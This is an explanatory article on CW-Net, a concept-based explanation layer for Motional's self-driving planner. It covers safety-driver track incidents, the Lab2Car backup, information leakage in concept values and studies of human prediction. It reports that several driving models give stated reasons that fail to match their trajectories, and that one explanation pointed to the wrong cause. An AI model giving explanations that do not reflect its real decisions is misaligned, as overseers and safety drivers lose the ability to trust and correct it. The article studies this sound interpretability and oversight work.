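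The most useful reading in the cyclist test was a near-zero value for BIKE. If the display had replaced the percentages with a short phrase naming the most active concept, it would have left BIKE out, and the driver would have had no reason to doubt the planner.

The software already has the detected objects and the activations, so it could make that comparison instead and alert the driver whenever perception detects a cyclist close by and BIKE stays low. The driver wouldn't need to read anything until then. The reverse alert, for a high ASV when perception has detected no stopped vehicle, would be much harder to get right. At the preprint's precision, it could go off in more than 40% of scenes, and drivers would soon ignore it. With a higher threshold it would go off less often, but it would also miss some of the phantom stops it was meant to catch.

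Training could reduce the time drivers need. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) lists training safety drivers among the uses of its closed courses. Drivers could learn there which activations tend to come before a stop. They would need to relearn this whenever engineers retrained C or R′, because the same percentage could then lead to a different decision.

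## What did the safety driver learn on the test track?

A safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher rode in the car during the tests. Kenny and colleagues describe three incidents from these drives. In each one, the driver had a reasonable explanation for why the car kept stopping, but the concept activations didn't fit that explanation, and a further check showed that the driver had been at least partly wrong. All three are in the November 2024 preprint. Tomov, writing about the published version, retells two of them, the ones involving the traffic cone and the cyclist.

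### Putting an experimental planner on a real car

A planner still in development may choose a trajectory that the car can't physically follow or that hits something, so the team used Lab2Car, another piece of Motional software, to run their planner on a real car. Both CW-Net and Lab2Car are "wrappers", but CW-Net goes inside the planner, while Lab2Car comes after it and can change the trajectory it chose.

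Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Lab2Car*, treat the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch and turn it into one that is safe to drive. With the safeguards on, Lab2Car works in four steps:

1. It fits a smooth curve through the points of the sketch.
2. It works out how far along the curve each obstacle is, and how far to the side.
3. It converts those positions into limits on where the car may go. Any road user within 4 metres of the curve narrows the space available. If one is within 2 metres, so that driving around it would be unsafe, the car must stay behind it.
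4. It searches for a comfortable trajectory that stays inside the limits and otherwise keeps as close as possible to the sketch.

The final trajectory covers the next eight seconds. Suppose the planner's sketch continues at a steady speed through the place where a cyclist is about to be. The limits rule out that part of the sketch, so the search returns a trajectory that brakes for the cyclist, even though the planner's sketch didn't include braking.

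Heim and colleagues tested this with Urban Driver, a different learned planner, on a private track. They first used a setting that kept the car on the road but ignored other road users. The planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead, and the safety driver took over twice to prevent a collision. With the stay-behind rule on, the car covered 1.3 kilometres without a safety takeover. When the researchers replayed a failure in simulation, Urban Driver's own trajectory led to a crash that the rule would have prevented.

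The safeguards also change how the car feels to the safety driver. In simulated scenarios of 30 seconds each, the stay-behind rule cut Urban Driver's front collisions from 0.063 to 0.010 per scenario. But the car travelled about half as far, and it accelerated or braked too hard more often, 0.76 times per scenario instead of 0.22. Heim and colleagues suspected that the software was receiving conflicting instructions, such as to follow a trajectory that speeds up while braking for an obstacle. These tests did not include CW-Net, but they show that a safety driver in a car with Lab2Car may feel braking that no concept in the planner has caused.

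### Where the tests took place

Kenny and colleagues say the drives took place on a "closed course or private lot", which agrees with MIT News's description of a private track. Tomov mentions public roads under a heading that names the Las Vegas Strip, so a reader could easily conclude that CW-Net had steered a car through city traffic.

The safety driver's incidents most likely happened on private ground, if The Rundown is right that a person was driving during the public-road recordings. The software can compute concepts and a preferred trajectory during a manual drive, but neither affects how the car moves. Only The Rundown reports the manual driving, so that detail is less certain than the rest.

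Motional has let related planners drive on public roads. DriveIRL, which the test planner was adapted from, drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route on the Las Vegas Strip without its safety filter. Phan-Minh and colleagues report that the operator overrode it twice for undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where taking over was mandatory, such as in construction zones. *TreeIRL* later reported further tests on public roads in Las Vegas. Those drives provide evidence about the planners but don't show whether a display of concepts helps anyone supervise them.

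A private track suits this kind of experiment because the crew can repeat a stop, remove an object and try again, which nobody could do on the Strip. But an almost empty track is an unusual place for a planner that learned from recordings of ordinary driving, so the car may behave oddly more often there than on a city street, or in different ways.

### Parked cars beside a pickup zone

In the first incident, the car stopped near a pickup zone, where passengers get in and out, and didn't continue. The driver thought the zone had caused the stop. This was a sensible guess, since pickup zones are awkward to drive in and a planner might well have learned to behave differently there.

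The display showed a high activation for CLOSE, which means that another vehicle is within 3 metres. The test car was next to parked cars, and when the crew moved it away from them, it was able to drive on. The driver could now deal with the problem by leaving more room beside parked cars before switching on self-driving.

However, the display couldn't have confirmed the driver's first idea. The team had two lists of concepts, and only the one not in use here included pickup zones. If the zone had been the cause, the screen couldn't have shown it, and the driver might have settled on CLOSE because it was the best match available.

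This drive also used the parallel variant, in which the original planner drives and the concepts are read out alongside it without affecting its driving, so CLOSE could not have stopped the car. The evidence for the explanation therefore comes mostly from what happened when the car moved. That test was useful, but it didn't isolate the effect of the parked cars, because moving the car also changed its distance from the pickup zone. It would have been better to leave the test car where it was and drive the parked cars away, or to park cars in the same arrangement somewhere with no pickup zone.

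Lab2Car is another possible cause. Its limits depend on objects within 4 metres and 2 metres of the planned path, which is about the range that CLOSE covers. A car hemmed in by parked vehicles might stay put because the planner's trajectory keeps it there, or because the wrapper can't find a safe way out. In Heim and colleagues' tests, a planner that uses hand-written rules to search for a path got stuck in a narrow gap. Urban Driver also kept planning to stay still after it had stopped, for reasons unrelated to the wrapper. Moving away from the parked cars would help with either problem. To find the cause, an engineer would compare the planner's trajectory with Lab2Car's output. If only the planner's trajectory moves off, the wrapper is holding the car.

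The driver didn't need to know which it was to get the car moving. Someone trying to repair the planner would.

### A stop beside a traffic cone

On another drive, the car stopped each time it reached a traffic cone. The driver thought the cone was the cause because it was the only obvious object nearby.

ASV, the concept for approaching a stopped vehicle, peaked during the stops, although no stopped vehicle was ahead. When the researchers removed the cone and the car drove the same stretch again, it still stopped and ASV still peaked.

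Kenny and colleagues also measured how similar the stops were by comparing their activation profiles, meaning how the percentages rose and fell during each event. Identical profiles would have a distance of 0. The distances between the stops with and without the cone were 1.12 and 1.6, while distances to randomly chosen events were above 200. As far as the concepts can show, the planner was in almost the same state whether the cone was there or not.

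The figure of 200 makes the match look more remarkable than it is. A randomly chosen event may differ in place, speed and surroundings. Two approaches to the same spot along the same path should look much more alike, whatever the reason for the stop. Comparing the cone stops with stops elsewhere on the track would have been a harder test. The small distances still support the narrower conclusion that removing the cone changed very little.

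The experiment is good evidence against the driver's explanation, but weaker evidence for Tomov's, which is that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. That is plausible, but removing the cone only tests whether the cone was the cause. Something else about the spot, such as a bend or a feature of the map, might have raised ASV with or without the cone. The classifier also gives many false alarms for ASV, so a high value during a single stop would mean little. The reading is useful here because ASV peaked as the car stopped both before and after the cone was removed.

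A driver without the display could have removed the traffic cone, watched the car stop again and ruled the cone out. How much the display added depends on when the crew read it, and accounts differ. In Tomov's version, the crew removed the cone first and then used the display to explain the result. They already knew the cone wasn't to blame, and the display gave them the next hypothesis. In The Rundown's version, the concept on the display came first and pointed away from the cone. That gave the crew a reason to run the test and may have saved them several wrong guesses.

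Either way, the driver's predictions should have improved. A driver who thought the cone caused the stop would expect trouble at every cone and none once it was gone. After watching ASV, the driver could expect the car to stop again at the same place with nothing there, and could look for the same rise in ASV elsewhere. But the driver still couldn't tell in advance which other empty stretches of road would trigger that rise.

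### A stop for a cyclist

The cyclist incident differs from the other two because the car appeared to behave correctly. It consistently stopped for the cyclist, and the driver credited the planner with these stops until the display showed BIKE below 1%.

Later analysis showed that the planner, which received no information about cyclists, was choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup system was stopping the car. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, according to Tomov and The Rundown, although MIT News's statement that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist" could suggest otherwise.

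The distinction affects how much danger there was, because if perception had missed the cyclist, any backup that relied on the same detections would not have braked for them. Since perception did detect the cyclist, the car still had one working safeguard, although the driver believed it had two.

The published accounts don't make clear which safeguard it was. MIT News describes an emergency braking procedure that started when the car got too close. Tomov calls it a "safety backup system", and The Rundown describes a backup braking system that overrode unsafe trajectories. None of them names Lab2Car. The Rundown's description would fit it well, while MIT's sounds more like a separate emergency brake.

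These situations are quite different for the driver. Lab2Car plans up to eight seconds ahead and can begin to slow early, so a stop it causes may feel like ordinary careful driving, which would make the driver's mistake easier to understand. An emergency brake that waits until the car is too close leaves the driver much less room if it fails.

Heim and colleagues had already warned that Lab2Car can mask unsafe planning, and suggested exposing it by comparing the planner's sketch with the final trajectory or by replaying the drive in simulation. For this fault, that comparison would probably be more direct than a concept. If the sketch runs through a cyclist but the final trajectory stops short, the planner is wrong and something else has corrected it. A low BIKE value shows only that the classifier has not found a cyclist in the planner's numbers, and this classifier was very bad at finding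 cyclists in the preprint's tests on stored data. The driver therefore had good reason to be suspicious but not yet to be sure.

The display had the advantage of being available during the drive. The Rundown notes that it helped prompt caution before investigators had found the full cause.

Relying on a backup can be reasonable. One planner that Heim and colleagues tested ignores moving road users by design and depends on Lab2Car to avoid them. It drove in casino pickup areas on public roads, among pedestrians and slow traffic, with no safety-related takeovers. The engineers knew about this limitation and had chosen safeguards to cover it. In the cyclist test, the driver did not know of any such limitation, and so had no reason to watch the backup more closely than usual.

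There was good reason to watch it, because Lab2Car's limits depend on predictions of where other road users will go, and those predictions can be wrong. Even with the stay-behind rule, Urban Driver had about one front collision per hundred simulated scenarios. That rate is for a different planner following vehicles, so it is a poor estimate of the chance of hitting this cyclist, but it shows why a car shouldn't rely on a backup alone to protect cyclists.

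### How the driver's behaviour changed

After noticing the low BIKE reading, the driver became more careful around the cyclist. Kenny and colleagues observed that the driver started each run by switching on self-driving from a lower speed than before. MIT News says a driver could respond to the warning by slowing down or returning to manual control sooner. Of these two responses, the preprint reports only the lower speed.

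A lower speed gives the driver a much larger margin, because the distance needed to brake grows with the square of the speed. In symbols, the total stopping distance is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the time the driver takes to react and a is how hard the car brakes. Take a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared. A car at 20 miles per hour then needs about 20 metres to stop. At 10 miles per hour it needs about 8. These speeds are only an illustration, but they show how a driver who no longer trusts the planner can buy time without giving up the test.

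The driver became more cautious, and later analysis of the planner showed that the extra caution was justified. This is more convincing than an opinion on a questionnaire, because people often say an explanation was helpful, and saying so takes no effort.

The change is harder to attribute to the display alone. By the time the driver slowed down, they had already seen the car approach the cyclist several times. That experience could have made anybody more careful, particularly if some of the stops felt late. A researcher studying whether the display worked was also in the car, and their conversation could have drawn the driver's attention to BIKE. Drivers being observed also sometimes do what they think the observer wants, without intending to.

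After seeing the reading, the driver probably still expected the car to stop for the cyclist, but was less confident that it would. That is an improvement in the driver's mental model, but it would not show up in a test where the driver only predicted whether the car would stop.

### What a comparison would have needed

The preprint reports no matching drives without the display, so there is no way to tell how quickly the driver would have worked out the same things by watching the car. This is the largest gap in the track evidence. The driver might have worked things out quite quickly in the cone incident, but in the cyclist incident probably wouldn't have done so until the backup failed, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

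Having the same driver repeat the runs with the screen off wouldn't solve this, because a driver who has learned that the planner ignores cyclists would still know it with BIKE hidden. The comparison needs different drivers, though not necessarily many. Suppose six safety drivers each approached the cyclist several times, and the researchers chose three of them at random to have the display. If the display made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three would be the ones who switched on self-driving at the lowest speeds. Six drivers would be too few to measure the size of the effect, but they could show whether there was likely to be one.

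The track tests involved few people and even fewer incidents. Kenny and colleagues also interviewed four safety drivers and one engineer, which adds professional experience but no further observed changes in driving. They left a fourth incident out of their account. The concepts were useful in all three that remain, so these incidents can't be used to estimate how often the concepts help. A fair estimate would need every unexpected stop on the track, including those where the display suggested the wrong cause or none at all. Given the classifier's error rates, there could be quite a few of these.

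The preprint also doesn't report takeover times, meaning how long a driver takes to regain control once the car starts to do something dangerous. A safety driver can understand a planner's faults very well after three or four runs and still be too slow to react on the first. In the incidents, the driver learned over repeated approaches, with time between them to look at the percentages and talk to the rest of the crew. On a public road there may be only one approach. According to the Rundown, it remains to be shown that the insight comes early enough for a driver to intervene reliably.

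Motional routinely takes some of the necessary measurements. Heim and colleagues counted each time the safety driver took over to prevent a collision, and Phan-Minh and colleagues separated overrides for bad driving from those that the test rules required. Comparing these counts for drivers with and without the display would show whether those with it intervened more often when the planner was about to make a mistake. The counts would also need to include unnecessary takeovers, because a driver who distrusts every low percentage might take over constantly. That would look cautious in the cyclist test but could cause trouble in traffic if the driver braked hard for no reason.

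## Does the explanation give the real reason?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner bases its final decisions "solely on these concept assignments". The design of the full version of the network guarantees this, no matter how badly the classifier performs, because the new reward layer, R′, receives only the concept assignments.

The guarantee is that the planner used only the numbers assigned to the concepts when it ranked the chosen trajectory highest among those available. Tomov's stronger claim, that a concept triggers any braking, also depends on four conditions, any of which can fail. The available trajectories must be sound, no other system can have overruled the planner's choice, the displayed concept must be the one that decided the ranking, and its number must measure what its name describes.

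The parallel variant lacks even the narrow guarantee. Kenny and colleagues accept that its explanations "may be less faithful", but argue that explanations of this kind are often faithful in practice, citing two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. Those methods estimate how a model's output changes when its inputs change. The parallel classifier has no such link to the output, so the record of LIME and SHAP is little evidence that its readings are right, though they may well be.

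### The fourth incident

One of the team's tests contradicts Tomov's claim. In a fourth incident, which Kenny and colleagues left out of their main account, the car braked for no visible reason while ASV was high, much as it had at the traffic cone. Anyone reading the display would have concluded that the planner was braking for a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Further analysis showed that the braking was caused by a failure in the trajectory generator, G, and not by ASV.

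G generates 146 candidate trajectories before the concepts are used. A rule-based method produces 143 of them by drawing smooth trajectories to points along the route, and the scene encoder supplies the other three. R′ can only select from these. If almost all of them brake, the car will probably brake whichever one R′ selects, and no concept on the list represents a poor set of candidates. Kenny and colleagues don't describe how G failed, so this may not be exactly what happened.

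It is less clear why ASV was high. The trajectory may have raised ASV, rather than the other way round. The classifier, C, takes descriptions of both the candidate trajectory and the scene as input, and in recordings of human driving, a car that slows to a halt often has a stopped vehicle in front of it. A candidate that brakes could therefore raise ASV even on an empty road. Some evidence in the preprint supports this. ASV was higher on the large open track than in the car park, the opposite of what its name suggests, and Kenny and colleagues attribute this to problems with the trajectory generator.

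The preprint's online study included the incident, showing some participants CW-Net's explanation and others a generic one. As with the other three incidents, those who saw CW-Net's explanation agreed significantly less with the driver's first idea about the stop. They may have been right to doubt it, but the explanation that swayed them gave the wrong cause. Kenny and colleagues then dropped the incident from their results. They write that the explanation could be said to have pointed them towards the generator fault, "which it ultimately did", but that they chose to omit the incident anyway.

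The team's view of the reading is plausible. A high ASV on an empty road is odd enough to prompt an engineer to investigate, and it can be a useful symptom even if it isn't the cause. Leaving the incident out is harder to defend, because it is the team's clearest example of an explanation that was convincing but wrong.

The incident also suggests another explanation for the traffic cone stop, since a failure of the generator G at that point on the route could stop the car and raise ASV with or without the cone. Kenny and colleagues may have ruled out a generator failure at the cone as well, but the preprint doesn't report a check. They could check by counting how many of the 146 candidates keep the car moving. If most do and R′ picks one that brakes, the fault is in the ranking, but if hardly any do, it is in G. The car could display that count beside the concepts.

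The concepts also can't explain anything that happens after the ranking. For example, the backup system that stopped the car for the cyclist acts after R′ has made its selection.

### Which concept decided the ranking?

Even when the candidates are sound and nothing overrules the planner, a concept shown with a high percentage may not be the reason for the decision. R′ chooses by comparing candidates, but the display shows the concepts only for the chosen one. With the team's list of 8 concepts, each decision depends on 1,168 numbers, of which the driver sees 8. With the list of 10, it depends on 1,460, of which the driver sees 10.

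Suppose, in an invented planner with two candidates, that the reward layer uses the rule

reward = 2 × ASV − 3 × CLOSE

and that C gives both candidates the same ASV.

| Candidate | ASV | CLOSE | Reward | Reward if ASV were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

ASV adds 1.8 to both rewards, so it cancels out when the planner compares them. "Stop" scores 1.2 higher whether ASV is 0.9 or 0. The whole difference comes from CLOSE, because continuing would take the car nearer to another vehicle. However, the display shows the values for "stop", which are 90% for ASV and 20% for CLOSE. CLOSE is low because the planner chose the trajectory that keeps it low, but a driver would naturally think it unimportant and pick ASV as the reason.

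R′ is a small neural network with several layers, so a concept with the same value for every candidate can still matter by interacting with another concept, as ASV did with SLOW in the earlier example. ASV may therefore have been relevant at the cone despite the cancelling argument, but a high reading doesn't prove that it was.

Concepts probably take similar values across candidates quite often. The training labels describe types of scenario, such as being at an intersection, and most of these are the same whichever trajectory the car follows. If every candidate in a scene has the same label, training pushes C towards giving them all the same probability.

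As evidence that the concepts matter, Kenny and colleagues report that the car tended to slow down when ASV rose above 50%. CLOSE also followed the car's speed, and a threshold fitted to data from all the tests accurately predicted when the car would stop and start beside the parked vehicles. These patterns are useful to a driver, who mainly needs to predict the car, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts cause its behaviour. The stop beside the parked vehicles happened with the parallel variant, so a concept can predict the car's behaviour very well without causing any of it.

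A more direct test needs no further driving. An engineer could take a recorded moment, replace ASV with a typical value for all 146 candidates, run R′ again and see whether the chosen trajectory changes. If it does, ASV mattered to the choice. Motzkus and Bernhard tested the features in their driving models in much this way. The result would need careful interpretation, since changing only one concept can produce combinations that weren't in R′'s training data. But it would let the display mark the concepts that affected the choice, which is closer to what people mean by a reason. The preprint doesn't report such a test.

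### What else can a percentage carry?

A concept can decide the ranking and still be a poor explanation if its number contains information that its name doesn't suggest. Researchers call this leakage. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives a definition that uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. A concept leaks information about the final decision when

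I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Y is the correct decision, C is the true label of the concept (not the classifier, here) and Ĉ is the value that the network computes for it. If CW-Net's number for BIKE tells you more about which trajectory to choose than a truthful "yes" or "no" about a nearby cyclist would, then BIKE leaks.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using images that contained no fours or fives, so the true labels were always "no". A second network was then trained to predict whether each digit was odd or even from the first network's two probabilities alone. It was right 69% of the time, when it should have done no better than guessing, at 50%. A digit that looks slightly like a four gets a slightly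 higher probability of being one, and the second network had learned to use those small differences.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete and both parts of the network train together. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made a task that depended on three unrelated concepts, but put only two of them in the network. A network given the true labels for those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With jointly trained concept values, it scored 0.999, because the values for the two listed concepts also carried information about the missing one.

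CW-Net meets all of these conditions. It uses probabilities, its list of concepts is short, and the copying loss trains C and R′ together. The preprint's results make some leakage almost certain. R′ picked the same trajectory as the black-box planner 94% of the time with one list of concepts and 95% with the other, although the concepts were right only 54% of the time on average.

R′ couldn't have matched the planner's exact choice so often using only yes-or-no concepts, even perfectly accurate ones. The shorter list has three options for steering (left, right and straight), two for speed (slow and stopped), and three concepts that mostly describe the surroundings (ASV, CLOSE and INTERSECTION). If the surroundings are the same for every candidate trajectory, only steering and speed can distinguish them. That sorts more than 140 trajectories into at most six groups, with over 20 in each on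 average, and R′ would have no way to choose within a group. It must therefore be using finer differences in the percentages.

Some of those differences are harmless. If SLOW is 64% for one candidate and 61% for another, the first may be a little slower, which most people would accept as part of what "slow" means. But the three-point difference could also reflect something the planner has detected about a pedestrian or the shape of the road, and a driver can't tell which from the percentages.

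Very low percentages can also hide differences. C computes a raw score for each concept, and a formula converts that score into a probability. Raw scores of −5 and −9 become about 0.7% and 0.01%, which look nearly the same on a display. Kenny and colleagues' description suggests that R′ takes the raw scores as input, where the gap is large. So a BIKE reading below 1% doesn't quite prove that BIKE played no part in the decision.

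*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make a model perform worse. The paper measures leakage by comparing a predictor that uses the true labels with one that uses the network's own concept values. For CW-Net, that would mean training one reward layer on the labels and another on C's output. The more closely the second layer copied the black-box planner compared with the first, the more information would be leaking.

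Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing leakage, as most researchers in this area want to do, is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, as it nearly always is in practice, because the model then has to decide without information it needs. In his tests on bird recognition, shortening the list did more harm to models that restricted leakage. His argument fits CW-Net well, because its concepts could hardly carry enough information to drive a car if they meant only what they are named for. CW-Net therefore probably needs some leakage to drive as well as the original planner.

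Instead of purity, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that a model should be trained to make better decisions when someone corrects its concepts by hand. An engineer could test this on CW-Net by setting BIKE to 100% beside a real cyclist and checking whether the planner chose a trajectory that gave the cyclist room. It might not, because C never learned to detect cyclists and R′ therefore had little opportunity to learn how to respond to them.

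The percentages also don't show why a concept is active. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles the training scenes labelled ASV, but not what makes it similar. The low BIKE reading didn't show its cause either. They suggest there may have been too few cyclists in the training data or that the focal loss didn't work, while their follow-up analysis found that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists. Each cause would need a different fix. As one remedy, they propose combining concepts with prototypes, which might let an engineer see which past scenes the current one resembles.

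### Explanations in words

A sentence can be much more specific than a percentage. It can describe things that no designer put on a list, such as a worker behind the cones or a flooded lane.

The British company Wayve introduced an early version, LINGO-1, in 2023. Wayve trained it on commentary that expert drivers spoke while driving on UK roads, according to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they're thinking*. Wayve's Jamie Shotton described it to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International as an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that it did not control the car. Its explanations therefore had the same weakness as those from CW-Net's parallel variant. In 2024 Wayve introduced LINGO-2, which Automotive World's *Driving with Language* describes as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. Such models take in camera images and produce both text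 and a trajectory.

A model can produce both text and a trajectory without the trajectory depending on the text. *SimLingo*, which presents a later driving model, warns that a model's answers "could be inconsistent with its behavior" unless training ties them to actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are now prominent examples of models that produce both text and a trajectory. NVIDIA says the "tightly coupled outputs" of Alpamayo 2 Super include a trajectory, a written chain of causes and a short label for the chosen action.

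Two NVIDIA researchers examined how closely text and trajectory go together in an earlier model, Alpamayo R1. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran it on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of degradation, including noise, fog and darkness. When the explanation changed, the trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average. When the explanation stayed the same, it moved by 4.1 metres. (Their formula appears to combine all 64 points of the trajectory, in which case 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres at a typical point.)

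A change in the explanation can therefore serve as a warning. It detected 65% of the large deviations and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. But the test compared each degraded image with a clean copy, which a car in real fog wouldn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also call the link "correlational rather than causal", because the same bad images may have changed both the text and the trajectory. The wording was also as confident about a clear lane in degraded images as in clean ones.

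In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for causation by rewriting the model's stated decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right, while leaving the images unchanged. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. In Alpamayo 1.5, the rewritten decision moved the trajectory about a fifth as far as blanking out the cameras did. The text had some influence, but the model was mostly responding to something else.

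They also checked whether the models went the way their text indicated. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo R1 in 59 of 121, no better than a coin toss. These figures may somewhat understate how often the models followed their text, because the researchers judged direction by the side where the trajectory ended, and a small nudge to the right on a left-hand bend can still end on the left.

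In another model, AutoVLA, the trajectory matched the stated decision in 187 of 202 scenes. Replacing the stated decision with one from a different scene moved the trajectory only about a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did, while deleting the text moved it 45 centimetres more. AutoVLA seems to need some text, but what the text means seems to have little effect on the trajectory. This is a problem for proposals to check a model's words against its driving as the car moves, which is the subject of *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). Such a check can catch a contradiction, but agreement doesn't show that the model drove that way for the stated reason.

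Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found a similar gap between stated and actual driving in rare and difficult scenarios. Alpamayo 2 had the best driving score of the ten reasoning models they compared, at 5.06 out of 10, but carried out all of its stated actions in only 14% of scenarios. When they hid the reasoning text from the part of the model that produces the trajectory, the score was 5.10.

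They then tried something closer to CW-Net. They extracted the actions from the text and used a simple model of the car's motion to turn them into a trajectory, so that the words determined the driving. Scores rose for eight of the ten models but fell for the two best planners, and Alpamayo 2 dropped to 4.69. CW-Net lost almost no performance from its bottleneck. This may be partly because its percentages can carry more hidden detail than a few stated actions can.

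### Motional's case for concepts

The evidence on Alpamayo and AutoVLA supports Tomov's criticism of explanations in ordinary language. Six days after his article, however, Motional (2026) announced the release of nuReasoning, a dataset for training driving models to reason in words. It contains 20,000 clips of unusual situations, about 105 hours of driving. In one clip, a car stops in a construction zone at night. According to the annotation, it stopped for a small animal crossing the road, though a viewer might think it didn't know how to proceed. CW-Net couldn't have given this reason, because neither of its lists includes animals.

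The annotations in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may not give the driver's real reasons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, and trained annotators checked them. Gemini was given the trajectory that the car went on to follow and produced a reason that would fit it. Huang and colleagues therefore call the annotations "future-grounded explanations" and not a record of what the driver intended. Motional's announcement is less careful and presents them as showing why specific actions were taken. Kannan (2026), a Motional vice president, writes in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that the clips came from logs of human driving. If so, the animal annotation is a sensible guess about a person's decision and is not evidence of how a planner decides.

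Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that text is more useful in training than while driving. Training on the annotations raised their model's planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, with text generation switched off during the test. In a separate comparison, a version that wrote out its reasons before planning scored 70.2 and took 1.7 seconds per decision, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 23 metres. A version that didn't write out its reasons scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds. The faster version is the better choice for driving, but it gives no explanation.

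Motional's two projects are compatible. nuReasoning uses explanations to teach a model to drive, while CW-Net forces a trained planner to base its decisions on its explanation. A safety driver probably benefits more from CW-Net's guarantee that the explanation affects the decision than from richer language, since a fluent sentence that had no effect on the car could make the driver trust the car for the wrong reason. An engineer investigating a recorded stop can treat a sentence as a guess and check it, and may find it useful if it mentions something outside a fixed list of concepts.

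Tomov's argument is stronger against explanations in words than for treating any one concept as the cause of a decision. In a vision-language-action model, the text can be wrong or even missing and the trajectory may hardly change, whereas in CW-Net, changing enough of the concepts must change the ranking. But drivers see one high percentage, not the whole set of concepts for 146 candidates, and take it as the reason. Kenny and colleagues haven't shown how often that is correct.

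## Do the explanations help other people predict the car?

A safety driver on a test track can repeat a stop and discuss it with the crew, but most people would see it only once. For the November 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants watched videos of the three track incidents, in which the car stopped near parked cars, at a traffic cone and for a cyclist. Some saw CW-Net's explanation of each stop, while the others read only that the car had learned from human experts.

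Participants then rated, on a 7-point scale, how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief about the stop, for example that the cone had caused it. Those who read the generic sentence tended to agree (an average of 5.46, where 4 is the midpoint), while those who saw CW-Net's explanation disagreed slightly (3.37).

The preprint gives the size of this difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings, s:

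d = (5.46 − 3.37) / s = 1.58

This makes s about 1.3 points. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. We can also read d as the chance that a random person given the generic sentence agrees more with the driver than a random person from the other group. That chance would be 50% if the explanation had no effect.

| Incident | The driver's first belief | d | How often the person with the generic sentence agrees more |
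|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | The pickup zone caused the stop | 0.83 | 72% |
| Traffic cone | The cone caused the stop | 1.04 | 77% |
| Cyclist | The planner stopped for the cyclist | 1.39 | 84% |
| Overall | | 1.58 | 87% |

The percentages assume that the ratings follow a normal curve, which is only roughly true of a 7-point scale.

The overall d is larger than the other three, which would happen if the team first averaged each person's ratings across the incidents. Averaging smooths out people's quirks about a single video, so the spread shrinks but the gap between the groups does not.

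These results are unlikely to be due to chance. With 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the smallest effect (0.83) would run from about 0.46 to 1.20.

### Agreement and prediction

Kenny and colleagues wanted to show that explanations improve a driver's mental model of the car, which includes beliefs about causes. Each track incident began with a wrong belief about a cause, so it made sense to test whether other people would share that belief and whether the concepts would weaken it.

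The cyclist incident shows why asking people what caused the car's behavior can be better than asking them to predict it. The car stopped every time, so people would have predicted a stop whether they credited the planner or knew about the backup system. MIT News nevertheless uses this incident as its example of CW-Net helping the safety driver predict the car better in surprising situations.

The agreement rating is less useful in the cone incident, because a participant could strongly reject the idea that the cone caused the stop and still not know where the car would stop next. To predict that, they would need to know that ASV rises around these stops, how high it has to go and how much warning it gives. Researchers could test this by pausing a video before the car acts and asking participants what it will do.

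The generic sentence was also a weak comparison because, unlike CW-Net's explanation, it named no cause for the stop and so gave participants no reason to doubt the driver's belief. People often become less sure of one cause when they hear of another, whether or not the new one is right. In the incident that the team later dropped, agreement with the driver's belief also fell significantly, even though the explanation pointed to the wrong cause.

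The generic sentence may even have strengthened the driver's belief. Human experts slow down for cyclists and obstacles, so people might expect a car that learned from them to do the same. A group with no explanation would have shown how much of the 2.09-point gap came from this. Another group could have seen concept readings taken from an unrelated moment. If their agreement had fallen just as far, that would have meant participants were probably responding to the official look of names and percentages rather than to what the readings meant.

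The differences between the incidents are some evidence against that. The effect was largest for the cyclist, where a near-zero BIKE reading contradicts the driver's belief. It was smallest for the parked cars, where a high CLOSE reading is compatible with a problem at the pickup zone, since cars often park beside one. This pattern is expected if participants thought about what the concepts meant, but three incidents are too few to establish that.

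### The published studies

The studies in the *Nature* paper tested prediction more directly. One had nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts, and the other, on situational awareness, had 99 people. The Rundown reports that predictions improved, including predictions of surprising events in the situational-awareness study. MIT News also says the explanations significantly improved predictions, but neither account gives the size of the improvement.

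The studies were run online and used recordings of real driving in Las Vegas. MIT News calls them "online simulation studies", but participants did not drive a simulator.

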